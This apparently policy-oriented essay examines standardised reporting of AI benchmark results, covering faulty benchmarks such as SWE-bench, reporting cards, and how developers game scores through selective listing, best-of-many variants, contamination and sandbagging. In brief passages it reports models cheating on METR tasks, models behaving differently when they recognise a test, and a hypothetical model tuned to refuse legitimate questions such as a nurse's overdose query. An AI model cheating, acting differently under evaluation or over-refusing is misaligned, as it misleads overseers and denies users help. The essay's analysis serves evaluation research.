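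OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the solutions.

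The faulty problems number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best published score at the time, 80.9%. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's problems, and some of those may have faults that make them too easy.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to the benchmark, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Later in 2026, OpenAI retracted its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers in a separate review, with five assigned to each task, counted 249 (34.1%).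 The success rate of leading models on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests count. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, leaked answers can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, so retiring a leaked benchmark may suit OpenAI. This motive is less plausible for SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI had to retract its own advice. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The audit's figure may be lower than OpenAI's because it used a narrower definition. OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lenient, and without those its two estimates fall to about 23% and 25%.

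A law that named SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026 would have forced developers to keep publishing a score that OpenAI considered misleading. An amendment replacing it with SWE-bench Pro would have been out of date within the year. These cases are strong evidence against writing a list of benchmarks into law, but much weaker evidence against requiring developers to state which benchmark they used.

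### What the fields themselves assume

Dhar and colleagues rely on this distinction when they write that EvalCards "are not rigid templates". In the coding example, a developer would have used the same column to write "SWE-bench Verified" in January and "SWE-bench Pro" in March. But a form also has to name its columns, and some of the names depend on questions researchers have not settled.

The column for the ability tested is one example. The OLMo card lists GSM8K under maths. The benchmark's creators presented it as a test of "informal reasoning", and Bean and colleagues note that it also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic. If the form requires one label, the developer has to choose between these interpretations. The developer's technical report for Qwen3-4B-Base used headings such as "General Task" and "Agent & Coding", so Dhar and colleagues investigated the benchmarks themselves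 to decide what each one measured. It would be safer to ask for the benchmark creators' own description and a link to it.

The zero-shot column causes more trouble. When Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish how the developers had prompted the models. The form had no way to record "unknown", so they put all 24 capability scores in the column for other types of prompt. A reader would naturally conclude that the developers had not used zero-shot prompts, when nobody outside the companies knew what they had used.

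Zero-shot prompting may also be the wrong standard for some models. Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, and worked examples are a normal way to show such a model what to do. For newer models that reason before they answer, the amount of reasoning allowed can matter more than the number of examples. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that AI 800-2, the US draft guide to benchmark testing, recommends recording this setting. EvalCards has no field for it. The revised EvalCards asks developers to distinguish zero-shot results from others and to make the prompts available, which is an improvement because readers can judge the prompts for themselves.

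Even the list of languages tested needs a definition. The first card for Qwen3-4B-Base gave the total as 66 languages but listed 65 codes, three of them for Chinese. Dhar and colleagues changed the total to 63 in the revision. The mistake is harmless on a sample card but would be a false statement in a legal filing. A trial with real developers would probably have caught it.

If a standard form had a field for standard error, developers would also have to state which kind of accuracy they meant. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes how NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, while generalised accuracy is the share it would get right across all similar questions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100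 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with a standard error of zero. If the 100 questions are a random sample of a larger set, its generalised accuracy is about 80%, with a standard error of four percentage points. The developer could honestly enter either 0 or 4 in the standard error field.

NIST's guidance also proposes a statistical model that estimates generalised accuracy and the difficulty of each question. NIST tested it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The statistical model may become standard practice, but if lawmakers required it now, they would be choosing between methods that researchers are still comparing.

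Reports on agent tests need information that older reporting forms left out. An agent may take hundreds of steps, so its score depends on how much time and computing power the evaluator allowed. DCOD reports that the NIST draft gives a limit of 500,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as an example, with a weighting for input and output. If an agent solves 40% of tasks within that limit and 60% with ten times as much, readers cannot interpret either score without knowing the limit. EvalCards has no field for this limit except the footnotes. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent tests on the grounds that they raise extra questions about agents' reliability, the design of the harness and the set-up of the closed environment in which an agent works.

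The reply that a form only describes tests therefore succeeds for some fields and needs careful wording for others.

| Field | What researchers still dispute | Wording that could survive a change of method |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which ones are worth using | Exact name, version and part used |
| Ability | How to define it | The benchmark creators' description, with a link |
| Prompt | Which prompt makes models comparable | The prompt used, or "unknown" |
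| Uncertainty | Which accuracy to estimate, and how | The range, and what it covers |
| Agent limits | What limits are fair | The limits and harness used |
| Validity | How to measure it | Evidence, or "none known" |

The last row shows how far a form can reasonably go. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes checking whether models that do well on one maths benchmark also do well on others, and whether maths scores correlate more closely with each other than with scores for different abilities. The approach, borrowed from psychology, is sensible, but it is a research proposal. A developer can link to such evidence without a law prescribing a validity score.

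### Ways to keep a format up to date

EvalCards changed considerably within about a year. Dhar and colleagues added a block for outside risk assessments, relaxed the zero-shot requirement and stated that the format is "not intended as a final version". Critics can fairly say that a law based on the first version would already look out of date. But most of the changes were additions, so a reader who knows the new card can still read an old one.

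A versioned schema makes such changes manageable. Each report states which version it follows, and a new version may add fields but does not change the meaning of old ones. A statute could require developers to use the current version and leave the list of fields to a regulator or standards body, which would hold a public consultation before each change. This would be faster than passing new legislation, though it could still be slow. It would also give considerable power to whoever maintains the list. If large developers dominated that body, they could keep out fields they found awkward.

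The structure of Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards platform suits this approach. It stores facts about the benchmark, the test run and the model separately, and records each score at up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, any larger collection it belongs to, the benchmark, the part of it used, and the metric. For example, "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" becomes an accuracy score on the advanced section of MATH-500, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro would be separate benchmarks in one family, so a reader would be less likely to mistake a switch between them for progress.

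Separate storage also helps when a benchmark turns out to be faulty. A developer's report from January 2026 will still show its SWE-bench Verified score, and nobody is likely to reopen hundreds of old reports to add a warning. If every report links to one description of the benchmark, the maintainers need to add the warning only once. Evaluation Cards has a field that could hold such a warning, but it helps only if someone has the job of filling it in.

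Other standards cover one subject at a time. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, can include detailed questions because specialists in those subjects largely know what a reader needs. A fault in it would affect only those tests. But a developer might eventually have to fill in separate forms for biology, coding, persuasion and a dozen other subjects, which would bring back some of the duplication a common format is supposed to remove. A short common form with extra pages for particular subjects would be a reasonable compromise.

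NIST has begun with voluntary guidance, publishing AI 800-2 as an initial public draft open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". AI 800-2 covers three stages: deciding what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It concentrates on capabilities, although NIST says many practices also apply to other properties.

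A comment from Princeton University argued that accuracy is not enough and urged NIST to add reliability to the final version. A model that succeeds on average may still fail unpredictably, which matters a great deal to anyone who depends on it. The comment addressed what the guidance should contain and assumed that a final version would follow. NIST has since moved on to other subjects. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, requested comments on a draft about measuring uplift, broadly how much more people can do with an AI system than without it.

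Voluntary guidance lets NIST correct a mistake without leaving any developer in breach of the law. But developers can ignore it, as most ignored earlier reporting forms. Guidance is therefore a good way to test a reporting field before making it compulsory, provided someone records which developers filled it in, how long it took them and whether readers understood the answers.

### The cost of waiting

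Buyers are already making decisions with the evidence they have. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported in March 2026 that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, would work with NIST to test AI models before agencies use them. They also planned guidelines and checklists for other agencies. If legislators wait for the science to mature, agencies and large customers will write their own forms, and developers may have to fill in several of them.

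Some information is also lost if developers don't record it at the time of the test. When Dhar and colleagues revised their paper in 2026, they still could not find out how Google had prompted Gemini Flash 2.0, which it announced in December 2024. Google may have a record, but a smaller developer might not have kept one. A reporting field that proves useless wastes a few minutes per test until a regulator deletes it, which is less harmful than permanently losing a prompt because nobody recorded it.

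Poor reporting also slows the research that critics want to wait for. Akhtar and colleagues excluded benchmarks with unclear procedures or too little data, and they complain that leaderboards use different set-ups and often leave out new models. Better records would have given them more benchmarks to study and more reliable estimates of chance variation. Reuel, a lead author on that study, also led the work on Evaluation Cards, so at least some researchers who document the weaknesses of benchmarks see common reporting as part of the solution. However, their support for a permissive standard does not mean they support a legal duty.

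The objection is strong enough to rule out mandating a list of benchmarks, a zero-shot score or a statistical method. It does not justify delaying a requirement to report the benchmark's exact version, the metric, the prompt and any limits on an agent, as long as "unknown" is an acceptable answer. Researchers will still need those facts if they later decide the benchmark was bad. For the remaining fields, a legislature could reasonably wait for results from voluntary use, but it should set a date for the decision, because researchers are unlikely ever to declare evaluation science finished.

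## How developers can game a fixed format

A field can also lose its value because of how developers respond to it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) quote the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The usual short version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A score on a maths benchmark is normally useful to a buyer because models that solve those questions tend to solve others too. If developers work to raise that score in particular, it can rise without the model getting better at maths.

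Benchmarks are already targets because developers use them to advertise. Chowdhury and Kumar, who run organisations that sell or carry out other kinds of evaluation, argue in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that leaderboards amplify Goodhart's law and encourage cherry-picking. A mandatory format would therefore worsen or reduce an existing problem. A developer can list only its favourable benchmarks, report the best of many tries, train its model on the test, or fill in the form with meaningless phrases. A remedy for one of these tactics often doesn't prevent the others.

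### Listing only the favourable benchmarks

Most proposed formats let developers choose their benchmarks. According to *GardenBench* (2026), developers usually test a new model on a set of specialised benchmarks and publish only the results that show its strengths.

Suppose two models are equally good overall, but each beats the other on some benchmarks, and the differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer of one model runs 30 benchmarks and publishes the ten with the largest leads. Its model will appear to be a little over 3 points better on average. All ten scores are correct, and anyone who repeats those tests will get much the same results, so re-testing cannot reveal that the developer left out the other 20.

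There is less evidence than one might expect that such gaming distorts the overall picture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical model to place many AI models on one scale of capability. To check for gaming, it estimated the models' capability from nine benchmarks that at least one of eight large developers had publicised, and again from ten that none of them had. If developers were training for the publicised benchmarks or reporting them selectively, their models should look stronger on those nine. Their models did score 0.12 units higher on them, which is under three months of progress at the paper's central estimate of 0.55 units a year. However, random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the difference could easily be chance.

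However, such a test has little statistical power with only 19 benchmarks. It would also miss a developer that publicises a benchmark when its model does well and stops publicising it for the next model, because one public mention was enough to put the benchmark in the first group.

The obvious remedy is to require disclosure of every evaluation of the released model. In the example, readers would see the 20 missing results and the apparent lead would disappear. A regulator might struggle to discover an unreported test that a developer ran on its own machines, but if the developer had to sign a statement that the list was complete, leaving out a test would at least make that statement false. The requirement also discourages some testing, because a developer that expects to do badly in Swahili can avoid a bad result by never testing in Swahili.

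Preregistration deals with this gaming better. Before it sees the results, the developer files a plan that names the benchmarks, the model version and the number of attempts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends a version for chemical and biological risks, in which developers announce beforehand an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. Reuel and colleagues list preregistration in their reporting framework, but their platform leaves it to separate systems that a report can link to.

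Preregistering an evaluation plan is of little use if the developer already knows the results, so it works best with questions the developer has not seen. Companies test their models throughout development, and by the time a developer files its plan for the final version, it can usually guess which benchmarks the model will do well on. A regulator could require the plan before training ends, but some of the benchmarks might then be obsolete by the time of release.

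### Reporting the best of many tries

A developer can also report only its best result on a single benchmark. Suppose it makes several equally good variants of a model, whose scores differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution. On average, the best of ten variants will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 about 2.0. A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic, since it is the standard error of a score of about 72% on 500 questions. Reporting the best of 27 variants would then add about 4 points without any improvement in the model.

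This assumes that the variants' scores vary independently, but variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, so their scores rise and fall together. If each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain shrinks to √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the scores were independent.

| Variants tried (s = 2 points) | Expected gain if independent | Gain if ρ = 0.46 | Gain if ρ = 0.90 |
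|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 points | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured the correlation between variants in a family of fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. It was 0.90 when they pooled all the individual questions, but 0.46 for a combined score that gave two benchmarks equal weight. The second figure was lower because the smaller benchmark, with 1,319 questions against 14,042, accounted for about 91% of the combined score's variation due to chance. A developer chooses its best variant by the combined score, so the lower figure is the relevant one. But when Yang and Chen treated the subjects within the larger benchmark as the random sample, instead of individual questions, the correlation of the combined score rose to 0.92. They calculate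 that 27 similar variants require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

Choosing the best variant is also a normal part of engineering. If the variants differ in quality, some of the gain is real. If half the variance in scores reflects quality and half reflects luck, about 2 points of a 4-point gain should remain on a fresh test.

Luck inflates the top score on a leaderboard even if every developer submits only one model and makes no attempt to game the result. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect. They repeatedly drew small random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's actual size. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, two models tied for the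 lead at 79.2%, which the method estimated was 0.9 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The method uses only published scores, so it can't correct for variants that a developer tested but never published.

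Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model beat the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 failed an ordinary statistical test even before any allowance for hidden variants. Among the few that passed, a third-place result would lose its statistical support if the developer had tried three or more variants. A field for the standard error would therefore expose more weak claims than a field for the number of variants. A report should still include both, because buyers are most likely to act on the large leads that pass the ordinary test.

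If a developer reports the scores of all 27 variants, readers don't have to guess the correlation. The developer can also test its chosen variant once more on new questions and report that score, which removes the advantage of picking a lucky result.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. Singh and colleagues studied records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected around 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models.

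Singh and colleagues attributed ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they did not release. The researchers could not see those scores, so the study does not establish how much Meta gained.

The paper also estimates the possible gain through a simulation and a live test. It reports the simulation's results inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. For the live test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several members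 of the team, including its lead author, worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than the margin of error. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote.

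Much of the disagreement is over the size of s. By the formula above, a gain of 11 points from 50 tries implies an s of about 5, and a gain of 50 points from 20 tries implies about 27. The identical copies suggest a value in between, since their margins of error of roughly 20 points either way correspond to a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 such copies would therefore gain about 20 points before any new votes arrived. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of contests.

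A developer that picks the best of many scores is selecting for random error, so the objection stands even though Arena is right that the copies' scores were within the margin of error. Arena's point about new votes is stronger. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until it had 2,000 votes cast after the release. Benchmarks with fixed questions have no such correction, so a lucky score on MATH or GSM8K stays in the report until somebody tests the model on new questions. Arena's defence therefore would not apply to most standardised reports.

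Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number a developer can test at once, for instance at three. With an s of 2 points, the best of three independent variants gains 1.7 points instead of 4. A developer could get around the cap by testing three variants, then another three, so publishing every score is the more important demand. Arena said it would state that all developers may test multiple variants. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena had ignored the central issue in its first response, which was that vendors could test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

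In a separate accusation against Meta, its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. A table of such scores doesn't describe any single model that people can use. Requiring the exact model version beside each score would force the developer to disclose this or lie about it. LeCun's claim is one insider's account, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats it as a warning sign while accepting that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or impossible to prove.

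### Training on or near the test

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of web text and many benchmarks are online. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 500-question benchmark but has seen the answers to 100 of the questions and gets all of those right. Its score rises to 68%, although it is no better at answering new questions.

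Training near the test is harder to define. *The Benchmark Trap* describes developers who select training examples that closely resemble the test questions, which has much the same effect as memorising the answers. Singh and colleagues measured one version of this by training models on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions typical of those the leaderboard's users ask. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, while performance on other tasks of interest improved little. Arena objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not prove an equal gain with human voters. That is a fair point about the leaderboard, but mandatory reports would mostly contain fixed tests like ArenaHard.

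No clear line separates training on test-like questions from ordinary training. A developer whose customers want help with algebra should train its model on algebra, and some of the exercises will look like test questions. The important difference is whether the improvement carries over to new problems. A field labelled "Did you train on the test?" is therefore not very useful, because a developer that trained on a thousand paraphrases could answer no. It would be better to ask how the developer searched for overlap and how many overlapping questions it found. Few reports now include this information. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes a widespread failure to report contamination, even though the problem is familiar enough that researchers have developed ways to avoid it.

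An evaluator can check more directly by keeping some of the test questions secret and comparing the model's scores on the public and secret ones. The model in the example would score about 68% on the public questions and 60% on the secret ones. With 200 secret questions, that 8-point gap is only about twice its standard error, so a smaller leak would probably go unnoticed.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can record the secret test questions, because they all pass through those servers. Singh and colleagues report that such developers could collect all the prompts that users sent to their models on Chatbot Arena. In their own experiment, the share of prompts that Cohere collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Testing many variants in private can therefore give a developer training material as well as more chances of a lucky score. Evaluators have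 to replace the secret questions regularly, or make the developer agree not to store them.

Even with secret questions, a developer that can submit 27 variants and see every score can still publish the highest. Xu and colleagues point out that luck affects private benchmarks too. The evaluator therefore has to limit attempts as well as hide the questions. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and comparing their scores on public and secret questions may not reveal this.

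### Filling fields with empty phrases

A developer can answer every question on a form and still tell readers almost nothing. This is one form of the compliance washing that Dhar and colleagues warned about. The wording of a field determines how easily a developer can do this, as these invented answers illustrate.

| Field | Answer with no content | Answer that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
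| Prompt | "Industry-standard prompting" | The full text, or a link to it |
| Harness | "A typical agent set-up" | Software and version, tools, limit on steps |
| Contamination | "We took appropriate measures" | The search method and the number of questions it flagged |
| Variants tested | "Several" | 27, with every score |
| Limitations | "Performance may vary" | The languages in which the score fell, and by how much |

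Software that counted completed fields would give full marks to the answers in the middle column. Reuel and colleagues' platform uses the share of completed fields in a record as one of its signals. This does little harm as long as the platform gathers the information itself and sets no pass mark. But if a regulator required developers to complete 80% of the 28 fields, that percentage would become a target. Goodhart's law would then apply to the report as well as to the model, because a developer could reach the target with 23 answers like "appropriate measures".

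*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared recent model reports on chemical and biological tests with the STREAM standard and found that practices varied considerably between developers. Many reports gave basic information about how the developer had drawn out the model's best performance, but not enough for a reader to judge whether a more tailored method would have produced a higher score. Such vague answers are poor evidence of bad faith, because developers may not have realised that readers needed the detail, or may have held back information relevant to security.

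Developers can also answer "unknown" when they know the answer. A format needs to allow "unknown" while methods are changing, and a developer may not know how someone else prompted its model two years ago. But it has no such excuse for a test it ran itself last month, and the rule could forbid the answer in such cases.

Re-testing gives developers a reason to write useful answers. An independent tester picks a few results at random and tries to repeat the tests using only the report. If the answers do not contain enough information to do this, they are too vague, however long they are. A company that runs 30 evaluations on each of 12 releases a year reports 360 results, so re-testing 5% of them would mean 18 tests.

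Those 18 tests would also help to detect selection and contamination, provided they used new questions. One lower score is weak evidence, because an honest developer's published score may have been lucky. Over 18 tests, most of the luck cancels out. If every score has an independent standard error of 2 points, an honest developer's average should change by no more than about 1.3 points in most years. If a developer always published the best of 27 equally good, independent variants, its average would fall by about 4 points.

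### Hospital report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

Hospitals have faced similar incentives for longer than AI developers have. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues studied the effects in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using national records from Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people.

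Dranove and colleagues found that after the cards appeared, hospitals offered fewer bypass operations to severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the cards did not cover. The cards also improved the match between patients and hospitals, but on balance treatment used more resources and patients had worse results, especially the sicker ones. They concluded that the cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

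A hospital can lower its death rate by turning away high-risk patients. Suppose it operates on 80 patients who each have a 2% risk of death and 20 who each have a 12% risk. On average, four of the 100 will die. If the hospital refuses half of the high-risk patients, its expected death rate falls from 4% to 3.1%, though its surgeons are no better. Adjusting for risk removes this advantage only to the extent that the records show how ill each patient was.

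The evidence for this avoidance of risk is stronger than the evidence that the cards raised deaths overall. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* calls the avoidance the most consistently documented unintended effect of public reporting. It cites a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a bypass than to repair a torn aorta when the patients were at equally high risk. The state published results for bypasses but not for aortic repairs. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, describes Dranove and colleagues' evidence of higher average mortality as statistically marginal.

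Developers can raise their average score by picking easy benchmarks, just as hospitals can improve their average results by picking healthy patients. Hospitals did this even though they could not choose which operation the states measured, so making a benchmark mandatory would still leave some room for gaming. If a safety test counts only harmful answers, for example, a developer could do well by making its model refuse every question that looks difficult, including a nurse's question about a drug overdose. The nurse would be denied help, much like the patient whom the surgeon turned away. A report can discourage this by listing the rate of refusals to legitimate requests beside the rate of harmful answers.

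Gaming the hospital report cards itself hurt patients, because hospitals improved their figures by changing whom they treated. A developer that leaves out a weak benchmark misleads buyers but does not make the model worse. Training or tuning a model to raise its score is a closer parallel, because it changes the product.

### Whether a fixed format makes gaming worse

Developers can currently choose the benchmarks, metric, prompt and variant, and readers often can't tell what they chose. A reporting standard that only requires developers to describe these choices does not give them a new score to optimise. They are already tempted to list favourable benchmarks or publish the best of 27 variants, because good scores attract customers and publicity. Fields for the number of variants, the exact version and checks for contamination would make such gaming easier to detect.

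A fixed format could still make matters worse. Developers may focus on whatever the form displays most prominently and neglect abilities it leaves out. Readers may also trust a complete-looking official form more than a company's blog, so an uninformative answer on the form could mislead them more. The American and European laws on general-purpose models do not prescribe a common results table, so researchers cannot use them to compare gaming before and after one is introduced. On the available evidence, a descriptive format with precise fields probably reduces gaming, while one that names the benchmarks reduces selective listing but leads to more training on the test.

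A pass mark changes the incentives much more. Suppose a law requires a score of 80%, a model's true level is 78%, and s is 2 points. The model has a 16% chance of passing on one try, but the chance that at least one variant passes is 40% with three independent variants, 82% with ten, and 99% with 27. Passing lets the developer sell the model, whereas without a pass mark, reporting its best score would only overstate the model by a few points, and a reader who saw all 27 scores could correct for that.

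A legal threshold can also make developers want low scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* discusses sandbagging, which includes deliberately understating a model's capability, for example to avoid safety regulation. If a high score on a biological test triggered extra duties, a developer could report the worst of many runs, give the model too little time or use a poor prompt. Keeping the test questions secret would not prevent this, because the developer is not trying to raise the score. It would help if the format had fields for the prompt, the number of attempts and the computing limit, because an outside specialist could then see how little effort the developer had made.

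A legal pass mark therefore needs stricter rules than a reporting standard does. Someone other than the developer should hold the test questions, fix the number of attempts beforehand and decide how much effort goes into eliciting the model's best performance. If the law only requires a report, developers can keep running their own tests, provided they disclose every run.

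## How a summary can mislead its readers

A short report can mislead readers even when every number in it is correct and the developer has not selected results to flatter its model. It may replace several scores with one average, or leave out the margin of error or the test conditions. Readers may also mistake it for official approval of the model.

### One average for six datasets

The OLMo card reports a safety score of 80.6, averaged over six datasets. Dhar and colleagues could not find public scores for the individual datasets, so they could not tell how the model did on toxicity, bias or any other specific risk.

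Suppose one model scores 80 on each of six safety datasets, while another scores 96 on five and 0 on the sixth. Both average 80, so a buyer who sees only the average cannot tell them apart. If the sixth dataset tests replies to people in distress, a charity building a helpline should reject the second model, but a company that only translates manuals might prefer it.

Listing all six scores would lengthen the OLMo card from 10 rows of results to 15. Printing only the lowest score beside the average would take less space. In the example, the lowest score would be 80 for one model and 0 for the other. This is slightly unfair to the developer, because the lowest of several scores is usually an unlucky one, but the distortion is small compared with hiding a zero. If a model's true level is 80 on all six datasets and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the lowest will be about 76 on average.

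The Evaluation Cards platform handles averages by using the scores behind them. In one example from Reuel and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 63.4% across five benchmarks in the HELM Capabilities test suite, with 71.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The platform stores the five results separately, marks the mean as a summary, and excludes it from its own leaderboards. It can do this only because HELM published the five scores. No platform can recover the six numbers behind OLMo's 80.6 unless somebody publishes them or repeats the tests.

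### A score without its margin of error

A score of 80% on 200 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, if the questions are a random sample of the subject. A buyer who sees 83% on one card and 80% on another will probably conclude that the first model is better. If the models answered different sets of 200 questions, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 7.6 points, so the 3-point lead may be due to chance.

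If both models answered the same questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores depends on how often they disagreed. In both rows of this invented example, the models score 83% and 80%.

| Questions only the leader got right | Questions only the other model got right | Gap | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 points | 2.4 points |
| 18 | 12 | 3 points | 5.4 points |

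The lead in the upper row is probably real, while the one in the lower row could easily be chance. A separate margin of error beside each score would not be enough to tell these cases apart, because readers would also need the models' answers to individual questions. A one-page card has no room for those answers, but it can link to them, and the Every Eval Ever database can store them.

EvalCards has no column for uncertainty. Evaluation Cards flags disagreements between reports using the same 5% threshold for every benchmark, however many questions it has. On a 30-question test, getting two more answers wrong on a second run lowers the score by 6.7 points, enough to be flagged. Losing 150 correct answers on a 5,000-question test lowers the score by 3 points and is not flagged, although a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

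A card can include this information. *Position* (2026) proposes Fairness Cards for tests of bias, with fields for the prompt family, the test date and how much the results vary when the random settings change. The paper includes a completed card for the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For a general report, the simplest equivalent would be to write "80% ± 5.5 (200 questions)" in the score cell.

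### One model with several correct scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on one day in September 2026. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage the information available to the model during a long task.

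Both scores are correct, and which is more useful depends on the reader. Someone comparing Astra with a rival needs the 62.7%, provided the rival also used the Standard harness. A customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's own software may learn more from the 99.9%. A card that shows only the 99.9% can mislead readers who compare it with another company's Standard score, because they credit the model with a lead that may come from the harness.

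A report should therefore give the two scores in separate rows, each with its harness. If the format allows only one score, the Standard score is the better choice for a card meant for comparison. The harness can change the result by 37 points, so its name should be in the same cell as the score, not in a footnote.

Some results do not justify any single number. The non-profit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave the model's time horizon as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating, and said that none of these figures was robust.

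The way an evaluator treats cheating can greatly affect a model's reported time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate reaches 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, fails four and cheats on two. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those two attempts, and 60% if the evaluator counts cheating as success. The model's time horizon would therefore be shorter than these tasks under the first rule, equal to their length under the second, and longer under the third.

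The cell for GPT-5.6 Sol should read "no robust estimate", with the three figures and their counting rules in a note. Choosing the middle figure would hide the disagreement, and averaging the three would produce a number that no counting rule supports. If the format accepted only a number, the developer would have to claim more certainty than METR did.

### Blank cells and apparent approval

Dhar and colleagues wrote "N.A" where they found no public result, and this entry fills the safety sections for Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0. A hurried reader could take it to mean "not applicable", or assume there were no safety problems to report. "No public result found" is longer but much harder to misread.

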